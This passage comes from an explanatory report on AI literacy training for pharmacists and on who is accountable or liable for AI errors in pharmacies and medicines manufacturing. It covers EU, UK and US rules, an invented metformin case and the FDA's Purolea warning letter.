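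The Commission's earlier answers to employers' questions were more demanding in one respect. According to AESIA's *Article 4*, a page from Spain's AI supervision agency, the Commission advised that a human in the loop needs skills specific to the system they are using, and that asking staff to read the instructions may not be enough. The Commission also said that employers need not measure their staff's knowledge. Its answers interpret the old wording, so an employer could now argue that the law requires less.

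Once it takes effect, Article 26 remains the stronger basis for insisting on training for high-risk tools. The 2026 regulation allows the Commission to limit some AI Act duties for regulated products if other safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission can limit the duty in Article 14 to design systems for human oversight, but it cannot limit Article 26.

### Education standards and professional guidance

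Statutory regulators in Great Britain have gone further than Article 4 by naming the skill of finding errors. Their joint statement, *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in health and care professional education*, asks courses to develop students' ability to identify biased, inaccurate or misleading AI content. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC, 2026) announced it in February as the work of five regulators, and the GPhC also counts five, but the published version lists six, including the regulator of veterinary surgeons.

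The GPhC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy education and training* followed in April 2026 and covers courses for pharmacists, technicians and support staff. It describes the skill in more clinical terms, saying students and teachers should learn to identify AI-generated information that is "clinically inaccurate and/or harmful". It also says assessments should test a learner's actual ability. The GPhC will use the document when it accredits courses, so course providers have a practical reason to follow it.

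The document ends with 11 questions for course providers, including when students receive training in AI and how providers know that they are testing students' own knowledge. None is about how many AI errors students can find. The joint statement also says that learners and staff should have a "right to challenge", a phrase that the GPhC's version omits. The omission is unfortunate because official texts cover the ability to challenge an output or a superior less than any other skill.

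*Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, a 2025 policy of the International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP), says that pharmacists must always supervise and validate any AI process related to healthcare. It recommends teaching on machine learning, data and ethics, and practical training that includes simulations of real AI applications. Simulations are a good idea, but the policy doesn't specify how a pharmacist should validate an output or how long that should take.

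| Text | Subject knowledge | How tools fail | Checking | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, amended Article 4 | Employers consider it when planning training | General awareness of risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Statutory regulators of health and care professionals | Students must still meet professional standards | Bias and inaccuracy | Find errors; no method given | A right to challenge during education |
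| GPhC | Assessments test actual ability | Bias and inaccuracy | Find clinical errors; no method given | Only through critical thinking and autonomy |
| FIP | Relies on professional judgement | Fabrication, bias and lack of context | Validate; no method given | Protects autonomy; no training in refusal |

The British regulators also expect students to be able to explain their use of AI to patients. Explaining it can help the review. If a pharmacist tells the woman on gabapentin that the software used a kidney test from March, she may mention that she had another last week.

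Professional bodies focus on familiarity with AI. In January 2025, the Royal College of Pharmacy, formerly the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, published a policy calling for investment in AI skills and knowledge, according to Pharmacy Business' *RPS launches new policy on AI in pharmacy practice*. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance* (2026) reports that the policy also says staff need time to develop these skills, and that the Pharmacists' Defence Association has since advised pharmacists to identify where AI is used in their workflow. They have to do this before they can learn how any tool fails.

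*ASHP statement on artificial intelligence in pharmacy* (Bastow, Greszler and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, which represents pharmacists in hospitals and health systems. HCN's summary for clinicians, also titled *ASHP Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy*, lists understanding a model's strengths, weaknesses and failure modes as part of professional competence. It recommends basic AI education for all pharmacy staff, including prompt writing and methods of validating decision support. These are mainly skills for choosing and testing a tool, and the summary has little on questioning a single output under pressure.

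The same summary reports that 73 per cent of health systems expect to have to validate AI tools, but only 37 per cent feel ready to do so. If a hospital has never tested its dose checker on patients with poor kidney function, its pharmacists can learn about any weakness in that area only from the supplier or from mistakes.

Regulators are also training their own scientists. The European Medicines Agency reports that the EU medicines network, which includes the national agencies, introduced general AI literacy training in early 2026. The network has agreed to set up a wider AI training strategy and a pilot "prompt community", and is building a collection of validated prompts for tasks such as summarising documents. Separate EU principles cover how assessors should use LLMs.

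Better prompts can reduce errors, but they don't teach an assessor to find the ones that remain. Shared prompts could help assessors learn this if the network also recorded how each prompt fails. An assessor in Lisbon could then learn from an omission that a colleague in Stockholm had found in output from the same prompt. The agency describes the training but doesn't report whether assessors who took it catch more errors.

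### Whether training improves error detection

The think tank interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires. General frameworks exist, such as DigComp 3.0, which sets out the digital skills EU citizens should have, including those for AI. The think tank argues that workers also need training matched to their role, and that employers need a way to measure the result.

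Warning people about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since Lyell and colleagues describe a poor record for such attempts. Practice on realistic cases with feedback could work better, but that record is a reason to test such training before relying on it.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people confident in judging its output. In *Adoption of artificial intelligence tools among pharmacy students in Syria*, students gave themselves average scores of about 3.6 for how easily they could learn and use AI tools, but only 2.68 for dealing with incorrect outputs and 2.75 for evaluating credibility, both below the midpoint of the scale. These are self-ratings, so they don't show how many errors the students would miss. Students who know they struggle to judge an answer may even be safer than those who are wrongly confident.

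Qualified pharmacists may also be gaining most of their experience with AI on low-risk work. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that in a Royal College of Pharmacy survey in March 2026, 90 of about 140 respondents had used AI at work, 77 of them to streamline administrative tasks. Pharmacists interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. A pharmacist who uses an LLM every day to tidy up emails may come to trust it without ever seeing how it handles kidney function.

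A useful trial would randomly assign pharmacists to training or no training, then give both groups prescriptions with a mixture of right and wrong AI advice. It would need to count wrongly rejected prescriptions as well as missed errors, because training that only makes people suspicious would reduce missed errors but increase wrong rejections. To reliably detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of errors caught, each group would have to review nearly 400 wrong outputs, and more if some pharmacists are consistently better than others. Such a trial would be too large for a single pharmacy but feasible for a national regulator or a large chain.

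### Loss of skill

Pharmacists who leave routine reviews to software get less practice at them. The GPhC and the other British regulators list the loss of core skills among the risks of relying on AI. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, raises the same concern about FDA reviewers who use Elsa to synthesise evidence. If they spend less time with the original data, their judgement could weaken and they could get worse at spotting errors. The mechanism is plausible, but the article is a commentary and contains no measurements of such a decline.

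Measuring a loss of skill would mean testing the same people, working without AI, before and after months of using it, and comparing them with colleagues who had not used it. Studies that test people only once, including most of those on pharmacists and AI, can't show a decline. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, which suggests that a loss of skill could make reviewers more likely to accept errors. Those radiologists had probably gained much of their experience by reading mammograms unaided. A pharmacist who has spent ten years approving AI reviews may be equally senior but have had less practice working unaided.

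Pharmacists can lose some skills, such as doing the Cockcroft–Gault calculation on paper, without making patients less safe. But they still need to know that there are two estimates of kidney function and which one the dosing table uses, so that they can notice when a dose is based on the wrong one. Employers should work out which skills their reviewers need to notice mistakes and make sure they keep them.

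The obvious way to protect these skills is to have pharmacists do some reviews without AI. In Liu and colleagues' hospital study, however, junior pharmacists were slower and missed far more problems without AI. An AI should therefore check any unaided review for a real patient before the medicine goes out, which also gives the pharmacist immediate feedback.

### Trainees who start with AI

Trainees have a harder problem, because they may have to review work they have never learned to do themselves. In Great Britain this will soon affect prescribing as well as dispensing, as newly qualified pharmacists become prescribers. The GPhC also holds them personally accountable when they use AI (*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy*, 2026). If software drafts every medication review during training, trainees could qualify having corrected hundreds of drafts without ever writing a review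 themselves.

Banning AI from training would leave students unprepared for the job. The American Pharmacists Association article *Pharmacy education is shifting in the age of generative AI* quotes Laura Knockel of the University of Iowa, who says educators must both prepare students to use the technology and help them develop the thinking needed to verify it. The most direct way to do both is to have students solve a case unaided and commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Teachers could include AI answers with known errors, and take marks off for rejecting correct advice as well as for accepting wrong advice.

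For the gabapentin case, the student would first write down the clearance and the dose. If they then accepted the AI's 900 mg, the teacher could tell whether they had never known the right dose or had known it and deferred to the AI. The final answer alone would not show this difference, which matters because a student who didn't know the dose needs more pharmacology, while one who deferred needs practice in disagreeing.

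This approach works best under supervision, because students working at home can consult a chatbot before answering. The GPhC's demand for assessments of actual ability implies that at least some tests should exclude AI. FIP also recommends AI-powered virtual patients, which could give trainees more practice than a quiet pharmacy can. An experienced pharmacist should check the cases, because a model that confuses the two kidney estimates could pass that mistake on to a whole class.

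Workplace training is harder to fix than classroom teaching. Trainees traditionally learn the clinical check on straightforward prescriptions, which are also the ones employers most want to automate. If software handles those, trainees will see mainly the difficult cases it refers to a person. A pharmacy could reserve some simple prescriptions for trainees, but a qualified pharmacist would have to supervise them, and the work would be slower than letting the software do it. Employers who expect to need competent reviewers in ten years have a reason to pay for this now, but a chain that loses its trainees to competitors as soon as they qualify has much less reason to do so.

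## Who answers for AI in a pharmacy

Even a pharmacist who is good at spotting AI errors may have to answer for one they never saw because the dispensing software marked the prescription as needing no check. "Responsible" could mean having done the task, having to account for it to a professional regulator, or having to pay for the harm, and these can fall on different people.

Software can do a task, but it can't be accountable or liable because English law doesn't treat it as a person. A pharmacist can be accountable without being liable. For example, the GPhC can investigate a pharmacist for supplying a medicine carelessly even if the patient never took it, but a patient who wasn't harmed usually can't claim compensation. An employer can be liable without being at fault, because the law makes it pay for its employees' negligence at work. A software company may owe a patient compensation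 even though it has no professional regulator.

### A prescription marked as needing no check

In an invented case, a 71-year-old man collects metformin for type 2 diabetes every month. A pharmacist checked the prescription by hand in June. In August the man went into hospital with dehydration. In its discharge letter to his GP and pharmacy, the hospital gave his kidney function (eGFR) as 24 and asked the GP to review the metformin, which patients should not take if their eGFR is below 30. Pharmacy staff scanned the letter into his file.

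The surgery overlooked its copy and issued the usual prescription in September. The pharmacy's software compared it with the June prescription, found the same medicine, the same directions and no new warnings, and marked it as needing no clinical check. The dispensing pharmacist relied on the mark. The man developed lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and spent a week in intensive care.

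Nobody did a clinical check in September. The software only compared two prescriptions, and its rule did not cover scanned letters. Six parties had some control over what happened.

| Party | What they controlled | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Dispensing pharmacist | Whether to accept the mark or open the file | Professional judgement and reasonable care |
| Responsible Pharmacist, in charge of the premises that day | How the team worked that day | A statutory duty to secure the safe and effective running of that pharmacy |
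| Superintendent Pharmacist, the senior pharmacist in a company that owns pharmacies | Whether to allow the feature, and the procedures for using it | The equivalent statutory duty across the business |
| Owner | Staffing, targets and the choice of supplier | Compliance with the standards for registered pharmacies, and reasonable care |
| Software supplier | What the rule compared, and what the manual disclosed | Its contract with the owner, any duties under device law, and probably reasonable care towards patients |
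| Prescriber | Whether to renew metformin after the letter | Reasonable care, and accountability to their own regulator |

One person may hold several of these roles. The dispensing pharmacist is often also the Responsible Pharmacist, and in a small company the owner may be the superintendent too.

The prescriber made the first mistake and had the clearest warning. That does not excuse the pharmacy, because the clinical check exists partly to catch prescribers' mistakes. Within the pharmacy, responsibility depends largely on who knew that the software ignored scanned letters. If the supplier disclosed this in the manual and the superintendent never told staff, the superintendent has more to answer for than the dispensing pharmacist. If the supplier left it out of the manual, the supplier has more to answer for than the pharmacist.

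The result would be different if the hospital had written only to the surgery. A manual check of the pharmacy's own record would then have found nothing wrong, so skipping the check would probably not have caused the harm.

### What the GPhC requires

In its position statement of 20 April 2026, the GPhC expects pharmacists and technicians to understand the intended use and limitations of any AI tool, review its outputs for accuracy and bias, and raise concerns about errors. They must be ready to justify their decisions by explaining how they used their judgement. The GPhC may investigate anyone who fails to use it appropriately.

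The statement lists clinical checks in dispensing systems as one use of AI and does not prohibit it. But "no check needed" is an output, and a pharmacist can review it only by doing some of the checking that the feature is meant to save. The GPhC does not say how a pharmacist should resolve this. A supplier might argue that a fixed comparison rule isn't AI, since the regulator's definition covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs. That would hardly help the pharmacist, because the general professional standards apply whatever technology they use.

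Owners and superintendents have their own duties to carry out due diligence on AI tools, assess the risks, arrange suitable training and monitor the tools in use. They must be able to show at inspections that they have done this. An inspector could ask the owner in the metformin case who tested the feature, and on what kinds of patient, before it was switched on.

The GPhC can therefore pursue the pharmacists and the owner, but it says it has no role in regulating AI products or assessing their clinical safety. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, does that only if the software counts as a device. If it doesn't, there may be no health regulator with direct power over the company that wrote the rule.

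The Medicines Act 1968 sets out the basic duties of the two senior roles, and the GPhC is preparing more detailed standards. *Consultation on draft rules and standards for Responsible Pharmacists* (2025), which closed on 25 March 2026, describes what the regulator would expect of the people in those roles. The drafts are not binding until the GPhC's Council approves final versions, but the Act, the 2017 standards for pharmacy professionals and the 2018 standards for registered pharmacies already apply.

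Under the drafts, a Superintendent Pharmacist is directly accountable for meeting the standards but shares responsibility for safe services with the owner and the Responsible Pharmacist. The superintendent must also keep staffing levels under review with the Responsible Pharmacist. As one way to meet the standards, the drafts suggest managing targets so that they don't compromise anyone's professional judgement. This suggestion is the part most relevant to a pharmacist with too little time to open a file, and it would be stronger as a requirement.

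The drafts would also require superintendents to use technology to improve safety and services. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Proposed standards for responsible and superintendent pharmacists ‘risk patient safety’* (2026) reports that Community Pharmacy England, which represents pharmacy owners, objected that less technological processes can be just as safe. The Pharmacists' Defence Association said members had complained of software that tries to bypass the pharmacist's clinical check. It wanted the standards to make the superintendent responsible for the suitability of software and for any errors that deficient technology causes.

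The association is right that the superintendent should answer for choosing the software and deciding how staff use it, because a dispensing pharmacist can't test it. But the superintendent can't inspect the supplier's code either, so making them answer for every resulting error would shift the unfair blame from the pharmacist to the superintendent without giving anyone more control.

The Company Chemists' Association, which represents large pharmacy chains, argued that a Responsible Pharmacist can oversee a pharmacy without being there if they have remote access to clinical systems and staff can escalate problems. The drafts would keep the limit on the pharmacist's absence at two hours a day. In the metformin case, a remote pharmacist could have opened the scanned letter as easily as one at the counter, but would have been less likely to notice that the patient looked unwell.

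The new supervision law makes the status of an automatic mark more important. If software marks a repeat prescription as needing no check and an authorised technician dispenses it, the patient could receive the medicine without a pharmacist looking at that prescription. The clinical judgement remains the pharmacist's, so somebody will have to decide whether a judgement made in June still counts for a repeat dispensed in September.

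### Who would pay in England and Wales

The patient would probably sue in negligence. He would have to show that somebody owed him a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused his injury. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a professional usually meets the standard if a responsible body of colleagues would have acted in the same way, provided the practice is logically defensible.

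The pharmacist could call colleagues to testify that they rely on the same feature every day. The patient's lawyers could point to the Pharmacists' Defence Association's own advice to check every supply, which it wrote partly to protect pharmacists. That advice would not decide the case, because a practice can be responsible even if many in the profession reject it. The pharmacist would find it harder to show that it is logical to rely on a comparison that leaves out letters in the pharmacy's own files.

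*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a warning from Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors and other health professionals, that clinicians face legal risk whether they reject or follow AI advice. They may face a negligence claim if they reject good advice, and may be held liable for the AI's error if they follow bad advice. Both risks are real when software recommends a treatment or raises an alert. Rejecting the advice is less risky when the software recommends skipping a check, because a pharmacist who does an unnecessary check loses a few minutes but is unlikely to harm anyone.

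If several parties negligently caused the same injury, the patient can recover full compensation from any one of them. That party can then claim a contribution from the others. So the patient could sue only the pharmacist, who could then claim from the surgery and the supplier, although in practice the patient's lawyers would look for whoever was insured.

The employer normally answers for an employed pharmacist's use of AI. A self-employed locum is more exposed to personal liability, though the pharmacy owner may also be liable. In 2022 the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed patients a duty that he could not delegate to self-employed dentists, and a patient might use the same reasoning against a pharmacy owner.

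Locums must also arrange suitable indemnity cover. GPhC's *Professional indemnity requirements* page tells pharmacists to hold cover appropriate to the risks of their practice. Chambers' *What are the risks of using AI in pharmacy* adds that under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer may reduce or withdraw cover if the buyer did not disclose material information, and it advises pharmacists to take stock of the AI tools they use. This is good advice for owners, but a locum who works in a different pharmacy each day may not know in advance what software they will use.

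Suppliers are harder to hold liable. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But Phillips reports that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act, though the position isn't entirely settled and the Law Commission plans to review the law. AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, would be covered. A patient harmed by faulty software inside a pharmacy's dispensing robot could therefore rely on the Act, while a patient harmed by the same fault in a cloud service would have to prove negligence.

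Proving negligence would mean finding out how the supplier designed and tested its rule. The supplier cannot use a contract to exclude its liability for negligently injuring a patient, but its contract may require the pharmacy owner to reimburse it. A small pharmacy that accepts standard terms could therefore pay for the supplier's mistake.

Courts have given little guidance. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Complex and largely uncharted* reports that NHS England, in its advice on AI tools that transcribe consultations, describes liability as "complex and largely uncharted". The same could be said of liability for dispensing software.

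### Suppliers under the EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that companies that embed AI in medical devices or apps act as manufacturers under the directive. The directive's definition of a product includes software whether or not it is a medical device or classed as high-risk under the AI Act, so it can also cover ordinary dispensing software.

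If the metformin case happened in Dublin with software released in 2027, the patient would have to prove that the software was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the supplier was careless. Once a claim is plausible, the directive lets a court order the supplier to disclose the evidence it holds, and presume a defect if the supplier refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

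The directive's rule on shared blame matters most for pharmacists. A supplier's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else's mistake also contributed to the harm, so the supplier could not reduce the claim by arguing that the pharmacist should have opened the file. It could still seek a contribution from the pharmacy under national law. Patients can still sue pharmacists for negligence, but the directive also lets them sue the supplier.

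The patient could still lose if the court found that the software was not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. The supplier would argue that the software worked as described and that pharmacists were instructed in the manual to use their judgement. The patient could answer that busy pharmacists foreseeably trust a "no check needed" mark. Research on automation bias would support him, and a general disclaimer in a manual looks like a weak defence when the product is sold to save time on checking.

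### The United States

States are the main regulators of pharmacy practice in the US. Each state's board of pharmacy licenses pharmacists and pharmacies and typically requires a named pharmacist-in-charge, who resembles the British Responsible Pharmacist but normally holds the post continuously. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy publishes model rules, which have no legal force until a state adopts them. A chain that operates in 40 states may therefore have to satisfy 40 boards before it changes how its software handles checks.

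Since the early 1990s, federal law has required states to provide for a review of drug therapy before each prescription is dispensed to a patient on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The review must screen for problems such as interactions, wrong doses and conditions that make the drug unsuitable. Many states extended similar rules to other patients. Because the federal rule refers to each prescription, skipping a check and relying on one from three months earlier may not satisfy it. But pharmacies do much of the screening by computer, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a pharmacist will look at each prescription afresh.

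In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the federal definition of a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The supplier therefore avoids device regulation partly because a professional can check the output. If a pharmacy gives its pharmacists no time to check, it removes the safeguard that justified the exemption. Software that presents its output as not needing a pharmacist's check would be hard to fit within the exemption.

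American courts dealt with pharmacy software long before today's AI. In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a pharmacy chain advertised a computer system that detected drug interactions, then supplied a patient with two medicines that interact dangerously. The Michigan Court of Appeals held that by promoting the system, the chain had voluntarily taken on a duty to use it with due care. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy had a duty to warn when it knew of a patient's drug allergies and knew that they made the prescribed drug unsuitable.

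In both cases, the court considered what the company knew or promised as well as what the individual pharmacist did. That reasoning would help the metformin patient, since the pharmacy held the letter. But the decisions bind only courts in their own states, and neither involved software that learned its rules from data.

Pharmacy Times' *Carefully Consider Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence Use in Pharmacy* says liability for AI is complex because several parties are involved and clear legal frameworks are lacking. Pharmacists must act as a reasonable professional would. An employer may be liable if its staff are negligent or if it chooses or supervises a tool badly.

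According to HCN's summary of a statement by the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, pharmacists must lead the design and validation of AI rather than passively use technology developed by others. In a hospital with a pharmacy informatics team, this would give pharmacists more control over the tools they are accountable for using. It would help less for a pharmacist working alone in a branch of a national chain, where head office chose the software.

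### The liability sink argument

The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA) has warned for years that pharmacists could take the blame for their employers' software. PDA (2023) said it had first raised the issue with regulators in 2021, and already complained of systems that carry out clinical checks. Bone (2026), in *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*, reports that Mark DasGupta, the association's director of professional development, repeated the warning at a trade show in Birmingham on 11 October, saying the risk arises while AI regulation is at an early stage. The Pharmacy Show's programme for the talk, *AI in pharmacy* (2026), refers to a "growing gap between professional responsibility and system control".

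The argument is that it is fair to hold someone accountable for an error only if they could have controlled it. Control requires time, information and the power to refuse. Some pharmacies do not give their pharmacists these things, so it is unfair to hold those pharmacists accountable for the software's errors.

Blame requires control, but not every kind of responsibility does. The law makes employers pay for mistakes they could not have prevented, mainly so that victims get compensation. A person can also be asked to explain something they did not control. The dispensing pharmacist in the metformin case can reasonably be asked why they relied on the mark, and "nobody told me it ignored letters" might be a complete answer. It would be unfair to find misconduct while disregarding that answer. The GPhC's position statement does not specify how much weight its investigators will give to working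 conditions.

There is less dispute about what control requires, but a pharmacist can have formal control without practical control. Suppose the software lets the pharmacist reset the mark and open the file in two clicks. They have the information and the power to refuse. But if the pharmacy dispenses 10,000 items a month over 26 working days, it handles about 385 a day, and spending one minute on each would take nearly six and a half hours. A pharmacist who also gives vaccinations and advises patients can't do that. They could open some files, but nothing about this prescription gave them a reason to open its file.

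The evidence that some pharmacies deny pharmacists real control is weak, though the claim is modest. The association cites members' complaints but gives no numbers, and it has an interest in the answer because it is a union that also arranges its members' insurance. Pharmacy Business' *AI in pharmacy* describes a busy pharmacist who accepts software's low-severity rating for an interaction that is dangerous for a patient with poor kidney function. It attributes the error to the conditions that the technology creates for clinicians, not to the technology itself. But the software had given too little weight to the patient's kidney function, which is a fault in the technology. The example is realistic, but it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

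So the argument holds for some pharmacists, but nobody knows how many. It also supports a narrower conclusion than the term "liability sink" suggests, because an employed pharmacist will seldom pay the compensation personally. They can't pass on a GPhC investigation, though, and the greater danger for them is being the only person disciplined, which can restrict their practice or end their career.

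The association's own guidance, published in August, takes a "professional in the loop" approach, in which pharmacists retain active oversight, judgement and accountability for decisions that AI may influence (PDA, 2026). The phrase resembles "human in the loop" but requires the overseer to be a professional who can refuse on clinical grounds. It is vaguer about procedure, since the announcement does not say that a pharmacist must approve every output before it takes effect.

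The Pharmacists' Defence Association also tells pharmacists to be aware of the approval processes behind the AI they use, to justify their decisions independently, and to avoid unvalidated or unapproved systems. These aims are sensible for the profession but hard for an individual pharmacist to meet. An employee can't easily avoid the only dispensing system in the building, and may have no right to see its validation report. A patient's lawyer could treat the list as duties the pharmacist had failed to meet. The guidance would protect pharmacists better if it matched each demand on them with one on their employer, such as a duty to show staff the validation report.

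Defenders of strict personal accountability reasonably reply that when six parties share responsibility, each may assume that another has done the check. A pharmacist who knows that they alone will answer for a supply has a strong reason to open the file, and a strong argument when a manager tells them to hurry. If pharmacists could escape accountability by blaming software, some would check less. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person to question.

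This is a good reason to keep the pharmacist accountable, but not to make them solely accountable. The pharmacist still has reason to be careful if a superintendent is also held to account for switching on an untested feature. Sharing accountability may even strengthen the pharmacist's position, because a manager who shares the risk is less likely to tell them to hurry. Personal accountability also improves safety only where the person can act on it. If pharmacists don't have time to open every file, the threat of discipline won't change that, and it may discourage them from reporting near misses.

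Each party should therefore answer for the decisions it made. The dispensing pharmacist answers for relying on the mark, judged by what they knew and the time they had. The superintendent answers for allowing the feature, the owner for the workload, and the supplier for a rule that ignored letters and, if the manual did not mention this, for failing to warn about it. In the metformin case, the pharmacist would deserve some criticism if the letter was easy to see, and very little if it was hard to find among scanned documents.

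### The National Commission's recommendations

On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up a year earlier, recommended something similar for the whole health service. The commissioners had agreed early in their work that uncertainty about liability was a significant barrier to adopting AI, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. The Commission's final report, *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), is advice to government and creates no legal duties by itself.

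HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a proposed "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturers and providers should state which risk controls each side will operate. The commission hopes this will prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support.

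A contract of this kind could have prevented the metformin error. If it had required the supplier to list what its rule did not cover, and the owner to make up for those gaps, someone might have arranged for a pharmacist to read each discharge letter on arrival. But contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and a pharmacist employed by one of those parties would have no direct say in the terms. Large chains can bargain with suppliers, but an independent pharmacy may have to accept whatever division of responsibility it is offered.

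The commission is more tentative about compensation. It asks the health department to convene organisations from across the UK so that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. This recommendation leaves open whether a patient could claim directly from a software supplier without proving negligence, as the EU's directive allows.

The commission also proposes staged authorisation for new AI models, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would work under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe in real use. HTN adds that the first sites could be providers that can show they are ready for AI. Monitoring would continue for as long as a device is in use, with more regular performance reports, and the MHRA could fine manufacturers that break the law.

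For dispensing software, supervised use could mean that a pharmacist checks every prescription the software would have passed, and the supplier counts the problems it missed. Only such a comparison would show whether pharmacists can safely skip those checks. But the recommendation applies to medical devices, and a feature that compares a prescription with the previous one may not count as a device. The commission recognises part of this problem and wants a clearer definition of a device. It also notes that many suppliers register their own AI products in the lowest risk class by self-declaration, so regulators know little about the risks.

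Healthcare professionals still lack a clear answer about what they are responsible for in the meantime. *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (Bone, 2026) reports the commission's finding that they need clarity on their responsibilities. *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* (Marshall, 2026) notes that The Pharmaceutical Journal had told pharmacists the same more than 18 months earlier. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professionals, including the GPhC, said in response to the commission's report that professionals need to know what is expected of them.

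On publication day, the government promised a formal response later. *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (November 2026), by the law firm Weightmans, says the government backed the recommendations in full. Even so, fines and staged authorisation would probably need new legislation.

Pharmacies can improve their records without waiting for it. Weightmans advises healthcare providers to make sure they can later determine which AI product and version was running and how it influenced a decision. In the metformin case, a useful record would show that the software applied the mark, which information it compared, and whether the pharmacist opened the file. If the record showed only that the pharmacist had approved the supply, an investigator would see the pharmacist's name but not the rule the pharmacist had relied on.

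## Who answers for AI in companies that make and monitor medicines

Medicines law places duties on the company that makes or sells a medicine and on a few named roles inside it. Those duties stay the same when the company gives a task to a contractor or a computer. Responsibility for an AI error is therefore less open to dispute than in a pharmacy, where six parties can disagree about who should have stopped it.

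Patients can't test a tablet before they swallow it, so they depend on a regulator that can inspect the manufacturer and stop sales. If a manufacturer could transfer its duties by contract, it would have a reason to choose the cheapest contractor and check little of its work. The FDA therefore treats contract factories and laboratories as extensions of the manufacturer. AI suppliers are even less suited to taking over these duties, because medicines inspectors don't normally visit them.

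An inspector knows whom to question because the responsible roles are named. They include the quality unit in the US, and the Qualified Person and the qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance in the EU and the UK. They would still answer for their decisions if an AI tool had summarised the batch record or sorted the side-effect reports.

American law can also hold senior managers criminally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. He was convicted under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which also covers medicines. The Court accepted that officers could defend themselves by showing they had been powerless to prevent the violation, but an officer who chose to rely on an AI agent would probably struggle to show that.

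### The Purolea warning letter

In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the FDA applied the manufacturing rules to a company that had let AI agents write its quality documents. Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building in October 2025. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and its quality unit had not made sure anyone reviewed the batch records before release.

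The company told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, the templates that staff follow for each batch. The FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance.

Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, the legal requirement to show that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. It told the inspectors it hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

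| Provision | What it requires | What the FDA found or demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.22(a) | The quality unit approves or rejects products and reviews production records | The unit did not ensure review of batch records before release |
| 21 CFR 211.22(c) | The quality unit approves or rejects procedures and specifications that affect the drug | The company did not adequately review AI-written documents |
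| 21 CFR 211.22(d) | The quality unit has written procedures and follows them | The unit did not ensure that procedures existed or that staff followed them |
| 21 CFR 211.100 | The company has written production controls, which the quality unit approves | The company had inadequate controls and no process validation |
| Section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Manufacturing methods and controls conform to GMP; otherwise the drug is legally "adulterated" | The quality unit must clear AI output if production resumes |

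None of these provisions mentions AI, and the violation would have been the same if a human consultant had written the documents and nobody had checked them.

Checking the documents one by one might not have revealed the most serious problem, the missing process validation, because only someone who already knew the rules would have noticed it, and apparently nobody at Purolea knew them. The FDA advised the company to hire a qualified consultant if it resumed production, which is a better remedy than having the same staff sign off on the documents.

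AI was only one of Purolea's problems. The FDA did not find that AI had caused the insects or the missing microbe tests, and it reported no injured patients. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much harm AI does in factories, but it clearly shows whom the FDA holds responsible, because the agency addressed its letter to the owner and demanded nothing from the AI agent's developer.

### Reviewing every output

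Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI to help with good manufacturing practice (GMP), the FDA requires an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent.

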